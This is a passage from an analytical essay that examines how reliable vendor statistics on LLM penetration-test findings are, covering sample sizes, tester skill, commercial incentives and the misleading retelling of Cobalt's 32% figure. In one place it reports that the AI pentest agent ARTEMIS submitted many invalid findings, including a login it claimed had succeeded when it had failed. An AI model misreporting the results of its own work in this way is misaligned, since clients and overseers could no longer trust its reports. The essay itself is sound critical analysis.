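Cobalt advises clients to treat LLM testing as its own discipline, saying that folding it into web or API testing "misses the attack surface entirely". Kroll tests LLM features as part of a web application test. If Cobalt's clients follow its advice and buy the LLM test separately, more of the conventional findings will appear in other reports, and Cobalt's LLM figures will become harder to compare with Kroll's or with its own earlier ones.

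### Data that would separate these effects

The testing firms already have most of the records needed to separate these effects. They could remove the effect of newness by comparing first tests of LLM products with first tests of websites. Cobalt's records go back far enough to identify each website's first test on its platform, although another supplier may have tested the site earlier. The firms could also publish results for second tests of LLM products. If the share of serious findings drops sharply at the second test, much of the gap comes from newness.

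Comparing products of the same client would remove differences between careful and careless buyers. Suppose that 60 clients have each ordered a test of an LLM product and a first test of a website. Clients with a serious finding in both, or in neither, don't show which kind of product is worse. Of the rest, 20 have a serious finding only in the LLM product and 8 only in the website. If the two kinds of product were equally flawed, each of these 28 clients would be equally likely to fall on either side, and 20 or more would fall on the LLM side only about 2% of the time. Sixty clients would therefore be enough for a useful answer, provided the two tests were of similar length and scope.

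### Ten testers on one network

Competent testers can report very different findings on the same system. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each person worked for around ten hours. Together they found 49 distinct valid vulnerabilities, but each found between 3 and 13, so even the most productive testers missed almost three-quarters of them.

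The ten testers' findings overlapped little. They submitted 69 valid findings, covering 49 vulnerabilities. Most of the testers found the same two vulnerabilities, which account for at least 12 of the findings. The other 47 account for at most 57, so at least 37 of them appeared in only one tester's report. All ten testers probably missed many others.

Skill seems to have mattered more than hours, as the time testers spent actively typing didn't correlate with success. The best testers combined automated scans with careful manual work, while the weaker ones relied on tools without checking the results. The best were also more likely to use a flaw to get further into the network. In an LLM test, this could affect a finding's severity, as with the leaked password that scored higher once the tester had logged in with it.

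The study's scores also show how much the serious share depends on who does the test. A critical finding earned 8 points for severity, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1. One tester scored 29 points with four findings, which must have been three critical and one high, so the serious share was 100%. Another scored 13 with three findings. Every tester found at least one critical vulnerability, so these must have been one critical, one medium and one low, and the serious share was 33%. The overall winner had 13 findings, of which at most 7 can have been serious.

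The serious-test rate, by contrast, would have been 100% whoever did the test, partly because every tester could find something critical in a network of 8,000 machines. In a small application with a single serious flaw, the rate would depend entirely on whether the tester found it.

The study is limited as evidence about LLM tests. The network was much larger than a typical LLM application, so the testers could easily look in different places, and ten hours is short for work that usually takes one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues also say the sample was too small for formal statistical tests. But other comparisons show similar gaps. The student teams in *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021) worked independently and recorded over 450 vulnerabilities, some of them false, of which 191 were distinct.

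The cheapest tests can be nearly worthless. In an informal experiment, *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, the author hired several freelancers with overwhelmingly positive reviews to test the same deliberately flawed system. The first, who charged $20 and claimed a professional certificate, missed every high-severity flaw. The "serious flaw" in that freelancer's report was access to a decoy the author had set up to watch the testers.

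Clients rarely discover such differences, because they seldom buy the same test twice. Strahan (2020), writing for the testing firm Volkis, argues that giving several firms the same system and comparing their reports is expensive and proves little, since one tester may be lucky and the client may not get the same person next time.

### Skill in a new kind of attack

Tester skill probably matters more for finding LLM flaws than for finding most web flaws. Testers in Lin and colleagues' study used sqlmap, a free tool that automatically searches for SQL injection, and even a mediocre tester has a good chance of finding that flaw with it. There are automated tools for prompt injection too, but success often depends on wording that suits the particular application, and the same attempt may work only some of the time.

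Time limits also restrict what testers can find. Students in an exercise described in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) were told that professionals often work for more than three hours without finding anything. In a three-day test, a tester who needs a day to understand how a model uses its tools has at most two days left for attacks.

Testers also gain experience slowly. The busiest ones rarely complete more than about 20 engagements a year, according to Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019*, and non-disclosure agreements usually keep them from sharing what they found. LLM specialists have had even less practice. Kroll has more than 30 consultants and completed about 100 generative AI assessments in 2025, which is about three each, or seven if they work in pairs. If Cobalt ran some 67 LLM tests in a year, as its counts suggest, and put two people on each, at most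 134 of its roughly 500 testers could have worked on one.

Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, describe a chronic lack of security testers, which predates LLM applications and keeps companies from testing their software sufficiently. Cobalt reports that 23% of the 150 senior security leaders it surveyed complained of testers who lacked the specialised knowledge that modern systems require, especially at small consultancies. Cobalt competes with those consultancies, so its remark about their size should be read with some caution.

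*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a research paper on attacks against LLM defences, notes that participants in open attack competitions range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced. Their average success rate can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. A pentest can mislead in the same way, because one attacker more skilled than the client's tester could find what the tester missed.

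Inexperienced testers may miss LLM flaws, which lowers the counts. If they miss the flaws that take several steps, the share of serious findings falls too. Testers who have just learned from a checklist will also find what is on it. Someone who works through the OWASP list from the top starts with prompt injection and may run out of time before reaching the last categories. Prompt injection would then rank first among findings partly because it ranks first on the list. Flaws that aren't on the list, such as the debugging mode in SRLabs' example, may go unnoticed. Kroll says it goes beyond OWASP's categories for this reason.

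### Did the products change, or the testers?

Prompt injection rose from 11.5% of LLM findings in Cobalt's earlier data to 37.6% in its data for 2026. The checklist doesn't explain the rise, since prompt injection already topped it in 2023.

Kroll's results from the same period suggest that a good part of the rise in Cobalt's count came from changes in what testers found or recorded. Kroll found prompt injection in 92% of its 2024 assessments, or at least of those with any LLM flaw. Cobalt's testers recorded about 19 prompt injections that year in an estimated 28 to 55 LLM tests. Even if each was in a different application, only 35% to 68% of the tests had one. Cobalt's low 2024 count seems more likely to reflect flaws that testers missed or filed under another name than applications that resisted injection, though the two firms may have tested different kinds of application, and some of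 Cobalt's tests may have concentrated on the website around the model. In the 2026 data, Cobalt's count was 151 in perhaps 67 tests, or more than two per test.

The products have also changed. Kroll points out that agents can now take in outside material without the user noticing. An application with five outside sources could have five injection findings where a simple chatbot had one. This would raise the number of prompt injection findings even if testers had not improved.

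Both probably contributed, but the testers' share seems substantial. If so, the 2024 tests missed some LLM flaws, and the newer figures are more accurate. Cobalt could test this by having its current testers examine the original version of an application from 2024. It could also check whether the results of testers who worked on LLM products in both years changed more than the difference between old and new testers would suggest.

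### Courses, exams and accreditation

Until 2026, clients had little independent evidence of whether a tester understood LLM applications. On 16 June 2026, OffSec, a company known for its practical hacking exams, announced a course and certification for attacking AI systems, with a 24-hour exam (*Introducing OSAI*). OffSec says the course covers AI applications, the systems that fetch documents for a model, and the infrastructure beneath them. The training institute SANS also offers a course on penetration testing of AI systems, *SEC536*.

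These certificates are for individuals. CREST, an international non-profit that accredits security testing firms, now has two AI schemes for companies. It opened applications for the first, for firms that use AI in their own testing, on 28 July 2026 (Simpson, 2026). The second, for firms that test clients' AI systems, followed in August, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*. The ten firms in that title are accredited for using AI, which doesn't show that they can test an LLM application.

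Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that clients previously had no independent way to verify that a testing firm understood generative AI. CREST's August scheme now assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools and standards of evidence, and expects tests to cover the whole system, including data sources, memory, plugins and any other software that acts on the model's output. If many firms adopt this scope, LLM reports will contain more conventional findings, and the share of findings rated serious may fall even if the products don't change.

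Almost all the published LLM figures come from tests done before these schemes existed. Readers can't check how skilled the testers were, though many may have been excellent. Accreditation also examines how a firm works, not how much it finds. Firms could test their staff on an application with planted flaws and publish the share they found, as the freelancing experiment did on a small scale.

### What the firms say about automated tools

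Many companies also use automated scanners. Cobalt reports that 78% of the 455 security leaders and practitioners in the 2026 survey had seen automated tools miss real flaws. Infosecurity Magazine adds that 60% wanted stronger LLM testing but only 42% planned to expand manual testing.

The 78% is the share of teams that had this experience at least once, not the share of flaws that the tools missed. Cobalt's summaries include no comparable figure for human testers, but it is unlikely to be lower. Each of the ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study missed at least 36 of the 49 known vulnerabilities, so a client who hired any of them would also have had false negatives.

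It is unclear whether the survey's most quoted result measures what organisations do or what they prefer. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation fell from 29% to 9% in a year, while Cobalt describes full automation as a preferred approach. A team can prefer to have people involved and still use only scanners because it can't afford anything else. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn't The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) reports that 55% of the 500 leaders surveyed in November by the security company Intruder said they used AI pentesting across their environments. The two results don't strictly conflict, since an organisation can use AI pentesting without relying on it entirely, but they leave very different impressions.

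Cobalt also surveyed 198 of its own testers and reports that only 1% of them, about two people, considered AI-only scanning effective for finding high-impact flaws. The testers know the work better than almost anyone, but they also had a stake in the answer because AI scanning competes with them for jobs.

About a month after the results of the larger survey came out, Cobalt announced an AI-run test. *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that an AI system sets the order and priority of tasks and can return findings within 24 hours, while human testers review its plans and keep it within scope. Cobalt still recommends human-led tests for compliance and deeper reviews, so the product doesn't contradict its survey. The system draws on more than 10,000 critical and high-severity findings from past tests. Cobalt's LLM tests have probably produced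 about 200 such findings, roughly 2% of that number, so the system has far more data on conventional flaws than on LLM flaws.

### Tests that AI runs

AI systems can now do a good part of a tester's job. Lin and colleagues built an AI agent, ARTEMIS, from 2025 models and compared two versions of it with the ten professionals. One version placed second, with 9 valid vulnerabilities. The cheaper version cost $18 an hour to run, against about $60 for a professional.

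ARTEMIS's findings differed from the human testers'. It missed a flaw that 80% of them found, because exploiting it required using a graphical interface. It also broke into an old server that none of them had, because their browsers wouldn't load the page and ARTEMIS didn't need a browser. Between 18% and 45% of its submissions were invalid, depending on the version. In one case it reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

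AI agents still have more trouble with attacks that take several stages. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, summarises a review of 111 studies by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. Agents handle single stages well but then lose track of which passwords, sessions and routes are still valid. In one benchmark, complete attacks succeeded 31% of the time. A research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best system it was compared with did so in 3. The reviewers also advise against letting the same model carry out an action and judge whether it worked. Attacks on LLM applications often have several stages too, going from a hidden instruction to a tool and then to the data, so a weak agent might report the injection but miss the consequence that makes it serious.

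AI-run tests also vary between attempts, but researchers can measure this variation. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs against one unchanging target, the share of runs that fully exploited it ranged from 25% to 85% across models. One model took 98 different routes in 100 runs. For a client, the number of runs matters as much as the choice of model. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds 25% of the time will succeed at least once in ten runs 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). A firm that goes from one AI test per product to ten will therefore report more flawed products, even if the products haven't changed.

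In late 2026 people still control most of this work. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports on a CREST study of 26 firms that imitate specific real attackers, mainly for financial companies. Of these firms, 81% use AI beyond experiments, but none of the 11 regulated firms that answered the question lets it carry out testing on its own. The firms use AI most for reporting and assessment. That could affect the statistics sooner than autonomous attacks will, because it makes minor findings easier to write up, which would lower the share of findings rated serious. Among testing firms more generally, Simpson puts the share using AI at 69%.

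Cheaper automated tests may also bring in companies that never paid for a human tester, and if they are less careful than Cobalt's present customers, the rates will rise. Cobalt planned to make its AI-run test generally available in August 2026, so its next yearly report could be the first to include the results. Unless Cobalt reports them separately, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a change in the rates comes from the clients' software or from Cobalt's testing.

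## What the publishing firms stand to gain

The firms that publish figures on LLM flaws also sell LLM tests, and they use their reports to advertise those tests. To download Cobalt's 2025 LLM report, readers have to accept marketing emails from the company. One of the report's five recommendations is to "partner with an offensive security expert", and the last page lists reasons to hire Cobalt and links to its sales staff. A banner above Cobalt's blog post answering questions about the 2025 data offered 40% off a pentest of an LLM application. In its July 2026 press release, BreachLock recommends AI security assessments, which it sells.

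Cobalt's advice may still be good, and three of its five recommendations (controls on model inputs and outputs, closer vetting of suppliers, and cooperation between security and AI teams) don't require buying a test. But a company that earns money from concern about AI security has a reason to prefer alarming figures, which can affect its report even if nobody intends to mislead.

### Choosing, wording and leaving out

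A firm that compares several types of test on several measures ends up with dozens of numbers and has to pick a few for its headlines. In 2026 the fix rate for serious LLM findings was 38%, up from 21% a year earlier. In its April press release, Cobalt wrote that "just 38%" of these findings were fixed and did not mention the rise. Its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, also left out the rise when he discussed the figure in a blog post headed "AI Security is Falling Further Behind". The heading has some support, because the share of survey respondents who felt able to keep up with AI adoption had dropped from 64% to 51%.

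In the same press release, Cobalt described the fix rate for all findings as "stagnant at 52%", although it had reported 48% in 2025. The increase may mean little because the two figures cover different periods, but "stagnant" is the gloomier interpretation.

Wording can change a result more than selection does. The Cyentia Institute reported in 2026 that organisations with a continuous testing programme were 4.5 times as likely as others to resolve critical findings within three days. The download page for Cobalt's *Pulse Report* refers to organisations "remediating critical AI findings 4.5x faster than their peers". Cyentia's figure covers critical findings of all kinds, and it compares the likelihood of meeting a deadline, not speed. A team that always takes four days would never meet the deadline, although it is only a day slower than a team that always takes three.

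Cobalt also attributes the gap between fast and slow organisations to structure rather than spending, and it sells one such structure, continuous testing. Organisations that choose continuous testing may already care more about security, in which case they would fix flaws faster under any arrangement.

The most important omission from the Cobalt, CyberCX and BreachLock reports is the number of LLM tests. A firm that disclosed only 40 would show buyers how little experience it has and make a report based on "16,000 pentests" look less impressive. Kroll gave no count for its 2024 tests but gave one for 2025, when the number was large enough to help sell the service. The report writers may also assume that readers don't care about sample sizes.

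Honest mistakes can add to the effect, because people tend to check unwelcome figures more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose a draft contains ten errors that make the firm's product look more necessary and ten that make it look less necessary. If colleagues catch five of the first kind and eight of the second, the published report has five errors in the firm's favour and two against.

### The 32% figure in its retellings

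Cobalt's best-known LLM figure changed between documents. The Cyentia Institute calculated it as a share of findings. The table shows how it appears in later publications, including Cobalt (2025), the June press release for the LLM report, and Cobalt's *CISO Perspectives Report 2025* (2025), written for chief information security officers.

| Publication | 32% of what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
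| Cyentia Institute, 2025 summary | Findings | 13% across all pentests |
| Cobalt, April 2025 press release | Tests | Nothing |
| Cobalt, 2025 LLM report | Findings | Other types of test, without figures |
| Cobalt, June 2025 press release | Findings | Nothing |
| Cobalt, *CISO Perspectives* | LLMs and AI applications tested | Other types of test, without figures |
| Cyentia Institute, 2026 summary | Findings | 12% across all pentests |
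| Cobalt, April 2026 press release | Findings | 12% in the "overall dataset"; in the subheading, "all other vulnerabilities" |
| Cobalt, Ollmann's 2026 post | Gives only the ratio, 2.7 | "Traditional software" |
| Cobalt, 2026 *Pulse Report* page | Findings | 12% "across every other asset class" |

The largest change is from a share of findings to a share of tests. If all tests produce the same number of findings, 32% can be right for both only if every finding in the affected tests is serious. If half of them are, 64% of tests have a serious finding. The April 2025 wording therefore almost certainly understated how many LLM applications had a serious flaw. Making the applications look safer was against Cobalt's interest, so the error looks more careless than deliberate. Cobalt went back to "findings" in June, but the April release was still on its website in 2026 with its wording unchanged.

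The changes to the baseline mostly work in Cobalt's favour. Its "overall dataset" includes so few LLM tests that removing them would lower the 12% by about 0.2 percentage points at most, so the description "all other vulnerabilities" is nearly accurate. "Every other asset class" is inaccurate because the 12% is an average over types of test, and "traditional software" is inaccurate because the dataset also covers tests of networks and cloud systems.

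Cobalt has publicised its LLM fix rates without saying that they cover only serious findings. The headline of its April 2025 press release included "Just 21% of GenAI App Flaws Resolved" next to the statement that organisations fix less than half of all vulnerabilities. The comparable rate for serious findings overall was 69%, so the headline made the gap look smaller than it was. The 2026 download page for the *State of Pentesting Report* has the same omission, giving 38% as the rate for "AI vulnerabilities".

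Ollmann went further in a 2025 article whose title claims that "we're ignoring nearly 80%" of critical AI risks. The figure is the share of high-severity and critical findings that were unresolved. Some of these were recent, and clients had probably considered others and accepted the risk, so "ignoring" isn't accurate for all of them.

Trade publications mostly repeat the wording they receive. Cobalt claimed that LLM tests had the highest *proportion* of serious findings, but Help Net Security reported that serious flaws "appear more frequently in LLMs than in any other type of system". Supporting that statement would require a count of flaws per system, which Cobalt hasn't published. Security Magazine reprinted whole sentences of BreachLock's press release. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) gave the correct unit and baseline, as did the body of Cobalt's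 2026 release.

### How many companies test their AI products

Cobalt reported in its April 2025 press release that 95% of firms had pentested their LLM applications in the past year. In its LLM report two months later, it said that 66% regularly assessed the security of their generative AI products. These figures can both be true if 29% of firms had run a test but did not test regularly. Cobalt would have to publish the survey questions to settle this.

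An early page of the LLM report is mistakenly headed "Only one-third of respondents are conducting regular testing of their AI deployments". The text directly below gives one-third as the share who are *not* doing so, which agrees with the 66%. Readers could conclude that nearly all companies test their AI products, or two-thirds, or one-third, depending on which Cobalt document they read.

The 95% figure is hard to believe in any case. LLM tests probably made up only about 1% of the tests Cobalt ran in 2024. If nearly every company were buying one each year, that share should have been much larger, even with many clients going to other suppliers. Respondents may have counted automated scans or their own staff's checks as pentests.

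The press release also combines figures from two sources in one sentence. The 95% comes from a survey of 450 security staff, who may not be Cobalt's clients, and the 32% comes from Cobalt's test records. The sentence reads as if a third of the tests at the respondents' firms had found serious flaws.

### Existing checks

The Cyentia Institute's involvement is the strongest safeguard behind any of the published LLM figures. Cobalt calls the work "independent analysis" in its press releases and describes the 2025 report as "co-authored by Cobalt and Cyentia" on its download page. Cyentia lists Cobalt as its partner, and its suggested citation names both companies as authors. Cyentia could have done the calculations independently and still written the report with Cobalt, but neither company's summary gives the financial terms or explains who had final approval of the text.

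The retellings of the 32% figure suggest that the arrangement does some good. Cyentia's summaries give the right unit and baseline in both years, and the 2026 summary mentions the rise in the fix rate. The errors are in texts that Cobalt issued under its own name, one of which also mistakenly presented the chart of serious findings by industry as LLM data.

Cyentia receives only metadata, so it can't check the severity ratings for errors. Its summaries also leave out the number of LLM tests, though it must know that number.

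BreachLock has a weaker safeguard. It says it has contributed its data for three years running to the Verizon *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a widely read annual study of incident records from many organisations. Its founder, Seemant Sehgal, says it does so because "ground truth at this scale is worth sharing". Contributing the data lets outsiders see it, so a firm that invented records would risk being caught. But Verizon's use of the data in a study of breaches doesn't confirm BreachLock's own percentages. BreachLock's 2026 report still has basic inconsistencies. For example, a chart puts large enterprises at 35% of clients, but the text gives 37.1%. The report also describes the listed flaws in every AI application as "exploitable weaknesses", although the category includes missing security headers.

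Cobalt has also published favourable figures. They show long-term falls in repair times and in the share of findings rated serious, and its summary of the 2025 report includes the result that 57% of organisations resolve at least 90% of their serious findings. Publishing these counts in Cobalt's favour, since a firm interested only in alarm would have left them out, but good news can help sales too. Improvement in software that clients have tested for years suggests to them that testing works, which gives them a reason to test new software when its results are poor.

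Clients help keep ratings from being inflated. A serious finding can mean urgent work, awkward questions from an auditor, or a delayed launch, so a client who thinks a rating is too high has good reason to object. A firm that regularly exaggerated would lose business. But some clients may benefit from high ratings, such as a security manager who can use a long list of serious flaws to argue for a bigger budget. None of the firms publishes how often clients dispute a rating or how often the tester then changes it.

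### The same problem in other fields

Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) found similar weaknesses in estimates of the cost of cybercrime. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* shows that many of these estimates depend on the unchecked answers of one or two people. In a survey of 1,000 people, a single respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to an estimate for a population of 200 million. The paper also quotes earlier researchers who complained that security statistics often come from vendors and police agencies with a "vested interest in under- or over-reporting".

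Their point about sample size also applies to pentest reports. A US government survey of identity theft in 2006 reached 4,917 people, but only about 39 of them had suffered fraud that involved opening new accounts. All of the survey's information about the cost of that fraud came from those 39 people. Similarly, Cobalt advertises over 16,500 pentests, but its LLM figures probably come from a few dozen to a few hundred.

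The comparison with loss surveys is weaker when it comes to outliers. Reported losses have no upper limit, so one exaggerated claim can dominate the total. A serious finding counts as one however bad it is, and a tester usually has to demonstrate the flaw. A client with many findings can still distort a small sample, but it can't multiply the result by ten. Florêncio and Herley would give no weight to a survey that doesn't disclose its methods. That seems too strict for pentest counts, because the published percentages alone allow a fair estimate of the sample. It is reasonable for the firms' opinion surveys, because nobody verifies the answers.

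There is better experimental evidence on what happens when inspectors depend on the companies they inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which kept this system. For the other, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other technicians repeat a random fifth of the measurements, and in the second year tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

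Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by 80%, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The same auditors reported more truthfully for factories under the new rules than for those under the old ones, so the arrangement caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest people. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated. Its ratings differed more from those of an investor-paid agency when it had more business at stake.

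A pentest client also chooses and pays the tester, and outsiders often read the result. In the 2025 survey of 225 security leaders for Cobalt's *CISO Perspectives*, 48% said their organisations reviewed pentest results from software suppliers. A supplier with a serious finding could lose a sale. Testing firms are therefore probably under pressure to understate severity in individual ratings, as in Gujarat, but to overstate it in their yearly reports, whose readers are potential buyers.

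Client pressure for milder ratings could even widen the gap between LLM and web results. Clients order web tests to satisfy auditors more often than they do LLM tests. If they therefore push harder for mild ratings in web tests, the web figures would fall further than the LLM figures, and LLM applications would look worse by comparison. No published data show whether this happens.

The analogy has limits. A second technician can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal standard, but testers have no agreed way to rate a prompt injection. A factory with a bad report could face closure or a fine, while few pentest clients risk similar penalties. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. The random recheck is the most transferable part of their experiment, since a testing firm could copy it without help from clients or a regulator.

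### What a report should disclose

The testing firms already have almost all the information readers would need to check their figures, and most of it would fit on one page without identifying any client. The counts in the first item matter most, because readers can use them to work out the margins of error. A useful report would give:

- the number of LLM tests, the number of clients who ordered them, the number of findings, and the same numbers for the comparison group
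- the serious share and the serious-test rate for both groups, along with the median number of findings per test
- a baseline of web application tests from the same years, with first tests shown separately
- the dates of the first and last tests, the day of the count, and the results for the newest year alone, so that readers can see how much data overlaps with the previous edition
- the usual length of an LLM test, and the share of tests that covered only the chat feature
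- the rules for rating severity, including how testers treat harmful content and chains of flaws, and how often a second tester agreed without seeing the first rating
- the definition of "resolved", the share of findings that clients accepted as risks, and a half-life for serious LLM findings
- the records that the firm left out before the analysis, who paid the analyst, and whether the analyst approved the press release
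- the wording of each survey question and the number of people who answered it
- any change of method since the previous edition, with the old figures recalculated under the new method
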